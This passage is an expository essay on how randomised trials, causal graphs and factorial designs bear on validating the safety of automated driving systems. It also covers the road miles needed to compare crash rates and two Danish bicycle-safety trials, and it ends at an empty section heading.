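# Randomised Trials and the Safety of Automated Vehicles: What They Can Show, When Track and Simulator Results Transfer, and the Ethics of Road Experiments

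## Automated driving, causal questions and randomised trials

A randomised trial is an experiment in which chance decides which units receive a treatment. It is the standard way to show that one thing causes another. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) traces the idea to Charles Peirce in the 1880s and later to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, when most applications were in agriculture. The makers and regulators of automated vehicles also need to answer causal questions, such as whether a slippery road makes a crash more likely or whether a software change makes one less likely. Randomised trials can in principle answer such questions, but they are poorly suited to studying the safety of automated vehicles.

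### Automated driving systems and their validation

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. The engineering standards body SAE International sets out the usual classification in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the technology assists a human who is still the driver. A system counts as an ADS from Level 3, where it drives but may prompt a person to take over. At Level 4, it needs no one to take over within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because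 it acts only momentarily and leaves the driving to the human.

Validating the safety of an ADS means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for the traffic it will meet. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. They are based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as the ways to prove this. (A "trial" here is a drive on real roads, with or without random assignment.) The rules are not yet in force for the parties to the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations. A notice from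 the United Nations (2026) gives them until the end of January 2027 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

No amount of test driving covers every situation. In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues describe traffic as a domain with infinitely many dimensions and propose to reduce it to a manageable set of factors that explain how critical situations arise. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) build on that proposal, using the driving lesson as their model. A driving instructor tells the learner to slow down on wet roads because they reduce grip and so leave less room to manoeuvre. A learner who knows the reason can also cope with a slippery surface that never came up in a lesson.

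Developers have to give a machine the same understanding, such as whether low friction causes critical braking and whether slower driving would prevent it. These are questions about what would happen if somebody changed something, and records of what tends to occur together do not settle them. *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (2026) notes that traffic safety research has traditionally looked for associations between crashes and observable conditions.

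### Criticality, influencing factors and safety principles

Criticality is the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation if the situation continues. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) restates a definition under which criticality falls as the number of ways out of the situation grows. Engineers cannot measure criticality directly, so they estimate it with measures such as the brake threat number, which is the deceleration a situation requires divided by the deceleration the vehicle can achieve. Above 1, braking alone is not enough. The steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration, and Koopmann and colleagues use the larger of the two in their running example.

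A car travelling at 50 km/h with 30 metres in which to stop must brake at about 3.2 m/s². The maximum deceleration its tyres can deliver is roughly the coefficient of friction times gravitational acceleration. With a coefficient of 0.8, a fair value for dry asphalt, that is 7.8 m/s², so the brake threat number, the ratio of required to available deceleration, is 0.41. With a coefficient of 0.4 the ratio is 0.82, and with 0.2 it is 1.64, which means the car cannot stop in time.

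An influencing factor (Koopmann and colleagues write "criticality phenomenon") is a condition associated with higher criticality. Their main example is low friction, which they define as a coefficient at or below 0.4. This cut-off is a choice, and it treats low friction as either present or absent. For heavy rain, another of their examples, the threshold is 7.6 mm an hour in an American glossary and 10 mm at the German weather service. A badly chosen threshold can hide a real effect in the data. Because the definition requires only an association, a condition can qualify as an influencing factor without causing anything, and the purpose of the causal analysis is to find out whether it is a cause.

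A safety principle is a rule meant to reduce the effect of an influencing factor. Some principles make the factor rarer. For example, Koopmann and colleagues suggest that an ADS might refuse to operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. Other principles, such as "reduce speed", lessen the consequences when the factor occurs. In the braking example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h lowers the number at a friction of 0.4 from 0.82 to 0.52. That calculation assumes that nothing else changes when the car slows down, which may not hold in traffic. Neurohr and colleagues reported in 2023 that their work on deriving and evaluating safety principles had remained theoretical for lack of resources.

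### Confounding, and what random assignment does about it

Suppose a researcher records 10,000 situations in which a car has to brake, half of them in rain and half in dry weather. Drivers slow down in rain. Frost occasionally makes the road slippery in dry weather too, but drivers do not notice it and keep their speed. Braking counts as critical when the brake threat number passes some threshold. The figures below are invented.

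| | Low friction: critical braking | Normal friction: critical braking |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, slow traffic | 45 of 4,500 (1.0%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Dry, fast traffic | 30 of 500 (6.0%) | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) |
| All situations | 75 of 5,000 (1.5%) | 92 of 5,000 (1.84%) |

Low friction makes critical braking two and a half to three times as frequent in either kind of weather, but appears to reduce it slightly when all the situations are combined. This is because nine-tenths of the low-friction situations arose in rain, when drivers had already slowed down, while nine-tenths of the normal-friction ones arose at full speed. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (friction) and the outcome (critical braking, through speed) that distorts the apparent effect of one on the other.

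This error matters in practice because the procedure of Koopmann and colleagues drops any factor without a visible association with criticality before the causal analysis starts, unless an expert judges it relevant anyway. Experts would keep low friction, because engineers know about it, but they might not keep a less familiar factor with the same figures.

Medicine has the same problem. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but patients who take it die one and a half times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to people with heart problems. A physician who mistook that raw difference for the drug's effect would withhold a drug that works. Confounding can also produce an association between two things when neither causes the other. Peters and colleagues describe a study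 that linked night lights in children's rooms to short-sightedness and led to a patent application. Later researchers traced the link to short-sighted parents, who were more likely to leave a light on and to pass the condition on to their children.

Random assignment prevents the problem. Suppose the researcher could set the friction of the road by tossing a coin before each situation. The result of the toss would not depend on the weather, so about half of the low-friction situations and about half of the normal ones would occur in rain, and the rest in dry weather. With the rates in the table unchanged, we would expect 25 + 150 = 175 cases of critical braking among 5,000 low-friction situations, or 3.5%, and 10 + 50 = 60 among 5,000 normal ones, or 1.2%. Overall, low friction would make critical braking almost three times as likely.

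Tossing a coin to assign the groups balances them, on average, in every characteristic settled before the toss, including those, such as rain, that the researcher may not have measured or even thought of. This is the advantage of a trial over any statistical correction. Chance imbalances remain in a small trial and shrink as the trial grows.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph makes the assumptions in this example explicit. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others. The example needs five variables and five arrows:

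- rain → friction
- temperature → friction
- rain → speed
- friction → critical braking
- speed → critical braking

An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, so the graph's stronger assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence. This graph has no arrow from friction to speed, which assumes that drivers respond to the rain they see and not to the grip they feel. If drivers do feel the road and slow down, the graph needs that arrow, and their slowing becomes part of the effect of low friction. The graph also has no arrow directly from rain to critical braking, although rain also reduces visibility. Real graphs are far larger. Koopmann and colleagues' graph for low friction contains dozens of variables, including dew point, tyre pressure and road curvature, and it still leaves out every other vehicle that could affect the one under study.

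The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this means deleting all arrows into X and keeping the rest. For do(friction = low), the arrows from rain and temperature to friction disappear. Rain still slows traffic but no longer affects which situations are slippery, so the misleading connection through speed is gone. Assigning X by coin toss in a real experiment also removes the influence of its usual causes.

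The average causal effect is the difference in the expected outcome between setting a factor on and setting it off:

$$ACE = E(Y \mid do(X=1)) - E(Y \mid do(X=0))$$

With X = 1 for low friction and Y = 1 for critical braking, the example gives 0.035 − 0.012 = 0.023, or 23 additional cases per thousand situations. The ordinary comparison, without the do-operator, gives 0.015 − 0.0184 = −0.0034, which has the wrong sign. Koopmann and colleagues use the same definition with a measure of criticality as the outcome, and also define a ratio of the two expected values. In their small demonstration model, heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 40 to 60 per cent, which is an average causal effect of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5.

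An average effect can hide effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* describes a population of 20 in which a treatment kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died. The average causal effect is zero, although the treatment changes the outcome for twelve people. A change to an ADS could likewise prevent some crashes and cause as many others.

A randomised trial is one way to estimate quantities written with a "do", which describe the effects of interventions. Adjustment formulas can sometimes recover these quantities from ordinary traffic data, if the causal graph is correct and the right variables have been measured.

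### Three uses of a trial

People speak of "testing the safety of automated vehicles" as though it were one activity, and the phrase covers at least three different experiments.

A randomised trial can test whether a road condition, such as friction or the behaviour of other traffic, raises risk. Experimenters assign the condition at random, keep the vehicle the same, and record a measure of criticality or whether a collision occurs. For the behaviour of other traffic, *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of the average causal effect that a vehicle on the left has on whether a collision occurs.

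A trial can also test whether one design change helps. Researchers assign the software at random, for example a version that slows down on slippery roads or one that does not, so that both versions encounter the same mix of roads and weather. The trial may find no benefit even when low friction is a proven danger, because the new version may detect the slippery patch too late for slowing down to help.

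A randomised trial of whether a whole ADS is safer than human drivers would randomly assign each trip to the ADS or a person and compare crashes or injuries. The best-known figures come from comparisons without random assignment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises several of them for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Over 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below a human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. A later comparison, over 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo chose the streets and operating conditions, so these comparisons depend on a human benchmark that matches them. One of the analyses calibrated its benchmark by zip code for this reason. The totals also don't show which features of the system account for the differences.

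A German ethics commission held in 2017 that the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, a requirement known as a positive risk balance. Koopmann and colleagues point out that a claim of positive risk balance is causal, because it compares the harm that follows the introduction of an automated driving system with the harm that would have occurred without it.

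They accept that a randomised trial can measure the effect of an influencing factor on criticality and can prove that a single arrow in a causal graph exists. But they state three limits on such trials for automated driving. First, each trial tests only one causal assumption, so each related assumption needs its own experiment. Second, results from proving grounds (closed test tracks) or simulations do not usually transfer to real traffic without evidence of at least interventional equivalence, meaning that the causal models of the two settings agree on ordinary observations and on the result of every intervention. Third, experiments in real traffic can affect human lives, so researchers may ethically run only those they are reasonably certain will not increase criticality, and they can almost never obtain informed consent from the participants.

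## Why one randomised trial answers one causal question

In a hypothetical trial, an experimenter sets the friction of a road surface by coin toss before each of 2,000 runs. Critical braking occurs in 30% of the low-friction runs and 10% of the others. Chance aside, low friction raises the rate in that set-up by 20 percentage points. An engineer who wants a safer vehicle also needs to know what makes roads slippery, why slippery roads lead to critical braking, and whether slowing down would help. The trial answers none of these questions, because random assignment deliberately removes the influence of whatever normally makes roads slippery, and the experimenter did not collect the information needed for the other two.

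### The argument and its premises

Koopmann and colleagues divide the causal analysis of an influencing factor into four questions: what causes the factor, how strongly it affects criticality, how much of the criticality in traffic it explains, and how much a safety principle reduces that criticality. A trial of the factor answers the second question for the set-up in which it was run.

A randomised trial doesn't show what normally causes the factor being tested. Random assignment prevents confounding by making the factor independent of its usual causes, so the results contain no information about what those causes are. Suppose freezing rain causes nearly all low friction in one world, and worn tyres cause nearly all of it in another. If the experimenter sets the friction, the results can be identical in both.

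The difference matters for any safety principle that works by making the factor rarer. Suppose low friction occurs in 10% of braking situations on the road and the trial's rates hold there, so that critical braking occurs in 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% of situations. A developer proposes that the ADS refuse to drive in freezing rain. If freezing rain is the main cause of low friction, the rule might cut the share of low-friction situations from 10% to 2%, which would reduce critical braking to 10.4%. If worn tyres are the main cause, the share might fall only to 9%, and critical braking to 11.8%. The reduction in critical braking is eight times as large in the first case, but the developer cannot learn from the trial which case holds. That would require varying or observing the weather and letting friction change in response.

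Nor can the trial alone establish how much of the criticality in traffic the factor explains. Koopmann and colleagues measure this as

$$\sigma = 1 - \frac{E(\varphi \mid do(X=0))}{E(\varphi)}$$

where φ is the measure of criticality. The trial supplies the numerator, 10% in the example. The denominator is the average in ordinary traffic, 12%, so low friction explains about 17% of critical braking. Within the trial the average was 20%, because the experimenter made half the runs slippery, and anyone who used that figure would arrive at 50%.

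The trial also does not show how X acts on Y. Koopmann and colleagues write that trials treat the underlying causal influences as a black box, but whether a principle such as "reduce speed" works depends on those influences. They conclude that each parent of the factor in the graph and each proposed safety principle needs its own experimental set-up.

The one exception would be a principle that did nothing except switch the factor off. Its effect would be the trial's effect with the sign reversed, so no new trial would be necessary. Fitting tyres with better grip comes close, but it may also lead people who trust their tyres to drive faster.

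### Total effect and single arrow

A trial with two arms (one group with the treatment and one without) measures the total effect of X on Y, which is the combined influence along every path that follows the arrows forward from X to Y in the causal graph. The total effect equals the effect of one arrow only if the graph contains no intermediate variable through which X affects Y. Koopmann and colleagues also write that trials can quantify "single edges" (arrows) of the graph, but this is correct only under that condition. In the paper's generic example of a causal graph, the factor influences the criticality measure through two intermediate variables. A trial of that factor would measure its total effect on the criticality measure, but not the strength of any single arrow.

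Suppose an ADS senses wheel slip and slows down. Low friction then affects the frequency of critical braking in two ways, because the loss of grip raises it and the lower speed reduces it. Say low friction would add 30 percentage points if speed stayed the same, but it also makes the car slow by 10 km/h, and each 1 km/h reduction lowers the frequency by one point. If the effects are additive, a trial would find the total effect, 30 − 10 = 20 points.

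A more cautious ADS that slowed by 30 km/h would bring the total effect to zero. A researcher who concluded from this null result that friction has no influence on braking would be wrong, because both paths are strong and happen to cancel. A positive result proves that at least one forward path runs from friction to critical braking, but it proves that a particular arrow exists only if we already know there is no other path.

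An experimenter can isolate the path through grip by also fixing the speed, for example with a driving robot that never slows down. The effect at that speed is then 30 points. But fixing the speed is a further intervention, and the experimenter must have included speed in the graph to know that it was needed. Whether an effect appears as a single arrow also depends on how detailed the graph is. If an analyst inserts "available deceleration" between friction and critical braking, the old arrow becomes a path, although nothing on the road has changed.

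### One result, two models

If half the runs in each group of the trial that found 30% and 10% were at high speed and half at low speed, at least two models would fit the result.

| Rate of critical braking | Low friction | Normal friction |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, high speed | 50% | 10% |
| Model A, low speed | 10% | 10% |
| Model A, all runs | 30% | 10% |
| Model B, high speed | 30% | 10% |
| Model B, low speed | 30% | 10% |
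| Model B, all runs | 30% | 10% |

With 1,000 runs in each group, both models predict 300 cases of critical braking on the slippery surface and 100 on the normal one. If the vehicles then follow the principle "reduce speed on slippery roads", all 1,000 slippery runs take place at low speed. Under model A, the number of cases on the slippery surface falls from 300 to 100, the same as on the normal surface. Under model B, it stays at 300 despite the lower speed.

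Most engineers would favour model A, because stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, which falls steeply as speed falls. But model B could still be right, because drivers keep shorter gaps at low speed, and a car at half the speed with a quarter of the distance must brake just as hard. The trial's averages don't help us choose between the models. The reasons for preferring one come from mechanics and from knowledge of how drivers follow one another.

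The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have made a general argument out of cases like this. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, use the term "support factors" for conditions without which a cause stays inoperative. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. High speed is a support factor for low friction in model A, and in model B it is irrelevant. In their notation each unit i has its own treatment effect, which depends on its support factors w:

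$$\beta_i = \theta(w_i)$$

A trial estimates the average of these effects over the units that took part. In model A the effect is 0.4 at high speed and 0 at low speed, so the average is 0.4 times the share of fast runs. The average is 0.2 when half the runs are fast and 0.04 when a tenth are, so the effect of 20 percentage points depends on the mix of speeds as well as on low friction.

Deaton and Cartwright cite a collection of 29 estimates, from a range of countries, of how school attendance changes when governments pay families on condition that their children go to school. All but four are positive, but they range from −8 to +38 percentage points. These payments can work only where schools are near enough to attend and parents don't object to schooling, and those conditions vary from place to place. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that trials "tell us so little about why results happen",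 which puts trials at a disadvantage against studies that draw on more prior knowledge.

### Subgroups and mediators

One could object that the experimenter should have recorded the speed of each run. Splitting the results by speed would distinguish model A from model B, provided there were enough runs at each speed. Deaton and Cartwright recommend dividing the sample into such groups, preferably before the trial starts.

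Splitting the results by speed helps, but less than it seems to, because the experimenter randomised friction but not speed. The comparison between slippery and normal runs at high speed is therefore fair, but fast and slow runs may differ in ways other than speed. Suppose the fast runs all took place on a motorway and the slow ones in a town. Low friction might do more harm on the motorway because of its long bends, and a car that slowed down there would still have to get round them. Subgroup analysis shows where an effect is large, but whether the effect would shrink if somebody moved a vehicle from one subgroup to another is a separate causal question.

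Mediation analysis tries to show more directly how a treatment produces its effect. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The analysis divides the total effect into a part that runs through the mediator and a part that does not. The epidemiologists Suzuki and VanderWeele point out in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials* that even a perfect and very large trial cannot justify this division without further, untestable assumptions. Experimenters randomise the treatment but usually not the mediator, so the relationship between the mediator and the outcome can still be confounded.

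For example, an ADS might make 1,000 low-friction runs, half in dense traffic and half in light traffic. In dense traffic it slows down in 400 of 500 runs, and critical braking occurs in 40% of those runs and 50% of the rest. In light traffic it slows in 100 of 500 runs, and the rates are 5% and 15%. Slowing therefore reduces the rate of critical braking by 10 percentage points in both kinds of traffic. When the runs are pooled, however, critical braking occurs in 165 of the 500 runs with slowing (33%) and 110 of the 500 without (22%), so slowing looks harmful. Randomising friction doesn't prevent this error, because whether the ADS slowed depended on traffic density.

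Randomising X still lets researchers safely answer part of the mediation question, because it identifies the effect of X on everything they measure afterwards, including the mediator. If they assign a new software version at random and it fails to reduce critical braking, they can check whether the cars with that version slowed down more than the others. If the cars did not, the software probably failed to detect the slippery road or to respond to it. If the cars did, slowing by that amount at that moment may not have been enough, although some other change in the software could also have cancelled the benefit of slowing. Suzuki and VanderWeele see this kind of diagnosis as one of the main uses of mediation analysis. But the effect of speed on braking must still be inferred from variation in speed that nobody randomised.

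### Randomising several factors at once

The natural remedy is to randomise speed too. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who was designing crop trials at the Rothamsted research station in England, disagreed with the view that researchers should ideally investigate one question at a time. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called this view "wholly mistaken", because the answer about one factor often depends on another.

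His alternative was the factorial design, in which the experimenter assigns every combination of several factors. Two speeds and two levels of friction make four combinations, or cells, so 2,000 runs allow 500 in each. The experimenter uses all 2,000 runs to estimate the effect of friction, comparing 1,000 at one level with 1,000 at the other, and uses the same runs to estimate the effect of speed. Two separate trials would need 4,000 runs in total for the same precision.

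The design also measures the interaction, which is the difference in friction's effect between the two speeds: (50 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 40 percentage points in model A and zero in model B. Because the experimenter assigned the speed here, the result is direct evidence about whether slowing down would work. However, the interaction has roughly twice the standard error of the friction effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many runs.

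A multi-arm trial can compare several levels of a treatment. Deaton and Cartwright describe the RAND health experiment in the United States, which assigned families to different levels of insurance. Because it had many arms, the researchers could estimate that medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2% for every 1% increase in the patient's share of the cost. A driving trial could similarly compare speed reductions of 0, 10 and 20 km/h.

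A trial, then, answers questions about the variables it randomises and the combinations of them it includes. A trial with one randomised variable and one outcome answers one question, but "one trial, one question" is not true of every trial.

A factorial design can vary several factors in one trial, but the number of cells multiplies with each factor added. In their friction example, Koopmann and colleagues list nine variables that an analyst would have to account for to estimate the effect from ordinary data, among them speed, tyre pressure, tyre temperature and planned steering. If these nine variables and friction itself each took only two values, the design would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and 100 runs per cell would require 102,400 runs. Thirty factors with two values each, still a modest number for a graph of traffic, would give more than a billion cells. Two values are often too few,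 and Deaton and Cartwright note that five characteristics with ten values each produce 100,000 groups, far more than most trials could fill.

Experimenters can instead test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, which is called a fractional factorial design. Minitab, a statistical software company, lists designs that handle ten two-valued factors with 16 or 32 combinations instead of 1,024. But according to documentation from MathWorks, another software company, the kind of design that fits ten factors into 16 combinations may not separate the effect of a single factor from an interaction between two others. With 32 combinations, single-factor effects can be separated from two-factor interactions, but those interactions may not be separable from one another.

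*Fractional Factorial Designs*, a university lecture (Rocke, 2025), gives a small example in which four factors, A, B, C and D, are tested in eight combinations. The interaction of A with B then cannot be separated from that of C with D. Suppose A is friction, B speed, C tyre pressure and D the curvature of the road. If the analysis finds an interaction of 40 points, the engineer who hoped to confirm model A cannot tell whether it comes from friction and speed or from tyre pressure and curvature. Only prior knowledge that one of the pairs does not interact would settle the question.

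A trial needs far fewer than 1,024 cells if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Ten factors have 45 pairs, so a design that estimates the baseline, the ten single effects and all the pairwise interactions needs at least 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 cells, which is manageable. But ignoring interactions among three or more factors is risky in traffic safety. Ice forms when water and freezing temperatures coincide, and it matters most to a fast car in a bend, so the worst cases may well depend on four conditions at once.

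An experimenter also cannot both assign a variable and leave it free in the same runs, however many runs there are. If temperature and friction are each assigned by a separate coin toss, the experiment shows how the two combine to affect braking. It cannot show that cold makes roads slippery, because the coin toss sets the friction regardless of temperature. To learn whether cold has that effect, the experimenter has to assign the temperature and leave friction free to respond.

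Factorial designs work well when there are few factors, the experimenter controls all of them and runs are cheap. A simulator meets these conditions, and a proving ground meets them to a smaller extent. Factorial designs also suit software. A developer with two new functions, one that slows the car on slippery roads and one that lengthens the following distance, can assign them independently and learn about each function and their combination from four versions of the same vehicle. Factorial designs don't work for factors that nobody can assign in public traffic, such as the weather, or for factors that nobody thought to include.

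### Whether a trial needs a causal graph

Defenders of randomised trials can answer that ignoring causal structure is a strength. An experimenter who assigns the treatment at random doesn't need the correct causal graph that an analyst of ordinary traffic data needs, and causal graphs of traffic are easy to get wrong.

Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, go further. They grant the analyst a correct graph and measurements of every confounder, and show that this is still not enough. If even one of the confounders varies continuously, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the average effect across all the possibilities, however much data there is, unless the analyst adds assumptions about how smooth or simple the relationships are. In a trial the experimenter knows the missing piece, the probability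 π with which each unit receives the treatment. An estimate of the average outcome under treatment is then

$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Y_i X_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here X is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest. A treated unit that had a one-in-ten chance of treatment counts ten times, to represent itself and the similar units that went untreated. The estimate is correct on average whatever the rest of the causal graph looks like.

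In one of their simulations, a single background variable governs both the treatment and the outcome. As it rises, the probabilities of both switch together between 10% and 90%, and there are a hundred times as many of these steps as there are observations. The treatment has no effect, but a raw comparison would be expected to show the outcome in 82% of treated units and 18% of untreated ones. Adjusting for the background variable is nearly hopeless, because hardly any two observations fall within the same step. Methods that used the true probabilities had much smaller errors.

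Relationships in traffic are probably less jagged than that. Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, accept the mathematics but observe that nobody has measured how complicated such relationships usually are, so statisticians are relying on intuition. They also ask what a trial is supposed to be enough for. Each trial concerns a particular sample, site, time and version of the treatment. "Reduce speed" covers many treatments, from 10 km/h less at the first drop of rain to 20 km/h less after the first wheel slip, and a trial of one version doesn't establish the effects of the others.

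Even estimating a single effect requires some causal assumptions. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, stress that random assignment does not prevent differences from arising afterwards. A safety driver who feels that the surface is slippery may take over sooner, and the trial then measures the combined effect of low friction and a more alert driver. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments*, gives a longer list of such assumptions. Experimenters can often guard against these problems, but only if they know which differences to look for.

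The defence by Aronow and colleagues succeeds for the total effect of X on Y in the trial's own setting, but not for the other queries. The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Deaton and Cartwright concede that trials can estimate an effect without specifying the causal structure, but hold that this benefit vanishes when someone applies the result in a new context. The statistician Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejected much of their criticism of randomisation but thought much better of their discussion of how results generalise. Suzuki and VanderWeele, who would still want any new drug to have gone through a randomised trial, write that a trial typically examines "but one cause" in the presence or absence of many others.

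Trials can also rule out causal graphs. A clear effect of friction on critical braking refutes every graph that has no forward path from friction to critical braking. Models A and B both have such a path, so this result can't distinguish between them. A trial that keeps the surface slippery and randomises the speed could. Under model A, critical braking should occur in 50% of fast runs and 10% of slow ones, while under model B it should occur in 30% of both. Writing down the two models therefore shows researchers which trial to run next. Checking a whole graph this way would take a long series of experiments, so where the graph is good enough, Koopmann and colleagues prefer to use one set of ordinary traffic data to answer many questions.

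## How large a trial in public traffic must be, and what road experiments have been run

In 2,000 runs on a test surface, an experimenter can count hundreds of cases of critical braking. Crashes are the most important outcome in public traffic, but they are so rare that a trial may have to cover billions of miles before researchers can tell whether a lower crash rate is due to a safer vehicle or to chance.

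### Miles needed to compare two crash rates

Suppose researchers assign cars at random to an old or a new software version, and the cars in each arm drive M miles in total. If crashes occur independently, at a rate of λ₁ per mile with the old version and λ₂ with the new one, the count in each arm follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Dividing each count by M gives the observed rates, and the standard error of the difference between them is

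$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{M}}$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in 5% of trials when the two versions are equally safe. Researchers usually also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value 20% of the time, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for M gives

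$$M = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

If the old death rate is 1.0 per 100 million miles, a round figure of the same order as the American rate, and the new rate is 0.8, then M = 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04 = 353 in units of 100 million miles, or about 35 billion miles per arm. At 10,000 miles a year per car, each arm would need 3.5 million cars for a year. The table applies the same formula to other outcomes, all with illustrative rates.

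| Outcome | Old version | New version | Miles per arm | Expected events, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 20% fewer | 1.0 per 100 million miles | 0.8 | 35 billion | 353 and 282 |
| Deaths, 80% fewer | 1.0 per 100 million miles | 0.2 | 1.5 billion | 15 and 3 |
| Injury crashes, 20% fewer | 4 per million miles | 3.2 | 88 million | 353 and 282 |
| Injury crashes, 80% fewer | 4 per million miles | 0.8 | 3.7 million | 15 and 3 |
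| Hard braking, 20% fewer | 1 per 100 miles | 0.8 | 35,000 | 353 and 282 |

A trial needs more events to detect a smaller improvement, and the cars must drive farther to produce those events when they are rarer.

With an 80% reduction there would be only about 18 crashes, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula, but an exact test doesn't need that approximation. If the versions were equally safe, each crash would be equally likely to happen in either arm, like a coin toss. The probability of 18 crashes splitting 15 to 3 or more unevenly would then be 0.75%. With 3.7 million miles per arm, the exact test has a slightly less than 80% chance of giving a significant result, so a careful planner would add some miles.

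A trial to detect a large reduction in injury crashes is therefore feasible. About 150 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could complete both arms in a year. Detecting a 20% reduction would take 176 million miles over both arms, about three times the distance in the larger Waymo comparison, and only the biggest fleets could attempt it. No single developer could run a trial large enough to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. Anyone who claims that an ADS reduces deaths by that much has to argue from injury crashes and assume that deaths fall along with them.

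Kalra and Paddock estimated in 2016 that establishing the safety of an ADS with the desired confidence would take billions of kilometres of road testing, as *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) recounts. Comparing a single fleet with a fixed human benchmark takes fewer miles than a trial with two arms, because a known benchmark adds no chance variation. Distinguishing a death rate of 0.8 from a known 1.0 would still take about 18 billion miles. Driving 300 million miles without a death would also be informative, because a fleet with a true rate of 1.0 would have only a 5% chance of doing so. But both comparisons depend on a well-matched benchmark, which a randomised trial does not need.

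The formula gives a minimum. Some cars drive on more dangerous streets than others, so crash counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution implies. If their variance is twice what the Poisson distribution implies, the trial needs twice the miles.

### Two trials that counted crashes

Danish researchers have run two randomised trials with crashes as the outcome, although the vehicles were bicycles. In the first, which began in Odense in November 2004 and lasted a year, they fitted 1,845 bicycles with lights that flash whenever the wheels turn and compared their riders with 2,000 others. The team had 11,800 volunteers and assigned whole households at random so that children could take part (Madsen, Andersen and Lahrmann, 2013, *Safety effects of permanent running lights for bicycles*). Danish police record only about 6% of injured cyclists, so the team asked participants every two months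 to report their own accidents online. Participants reported 255 accidents, of which the police knew of only five.

Cyclists with the lights reported 18 injury accidents involving another road user, and the control group reported 50, a ratio of 0.39 after adjusting for group size. But the cyclists with lights also reported fewer injury accidents involving nobody else, which a light would be unlikely to prevent. They reported 51 against 75, a ratio of 0.74 after the same adjustment. In *Randomized trials and self-reported accidents as a method to study safety-enhancing measures*, Lahrmann, Madsen and Olesen (2018) suspect that volunteers' reports were influenced by their belief in the lights and by knowing which group they were in. They corrected for this by dividing the first ratio by the second, which gives 0.53, or 47% fewer accidents.

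The published 95% confidence interval for the corrected ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.91, which is about what chance variation in the 18 and 50 accidents alone would produce. The 51 and 75 accidents used for the correction are also subject to chance. Including that variation widens the interval to roughly 0.28 to 1.01, so the evidence for the lights is somewhat weaker than the published interval suggests.

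In the second trial, 3,402 cyclists received yellow jackets and 3,391 controls had to wait a year for theirs. *The effect of a yellow bicycle jacket on cyclist accidents* (2018) put the reduction in injury accidents at 47% before the same kind of correction and 38% after it. According to Lahrmann and colleagues, the corrected interval just reaches a ratio of 1.00, which would mean no effect. Cyclists in the treatment group who wore the jacket more often had 53% fewer accidents than the control group, and those who wore it less often had 21% fewer. Wearing the jacket more may give more protection, but how often people wore it was not randomised, and cautious cyclists may both wear it more and ride more safely.

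These trials were feasible because the expected effects were large and cycling injuries are common. If exposure is measured in months of participation instead of miles, the formula gives about 2,500 cyclists per arm, followed for a year, to detect the corrected effect of the lights. This is somewhat more than the team had. A trial of an ADS could avoid most of the reporting bias by taking collisions from vehicle logs, but the collisions would take much longer to accumulate.

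### Software comparisons on customer cars

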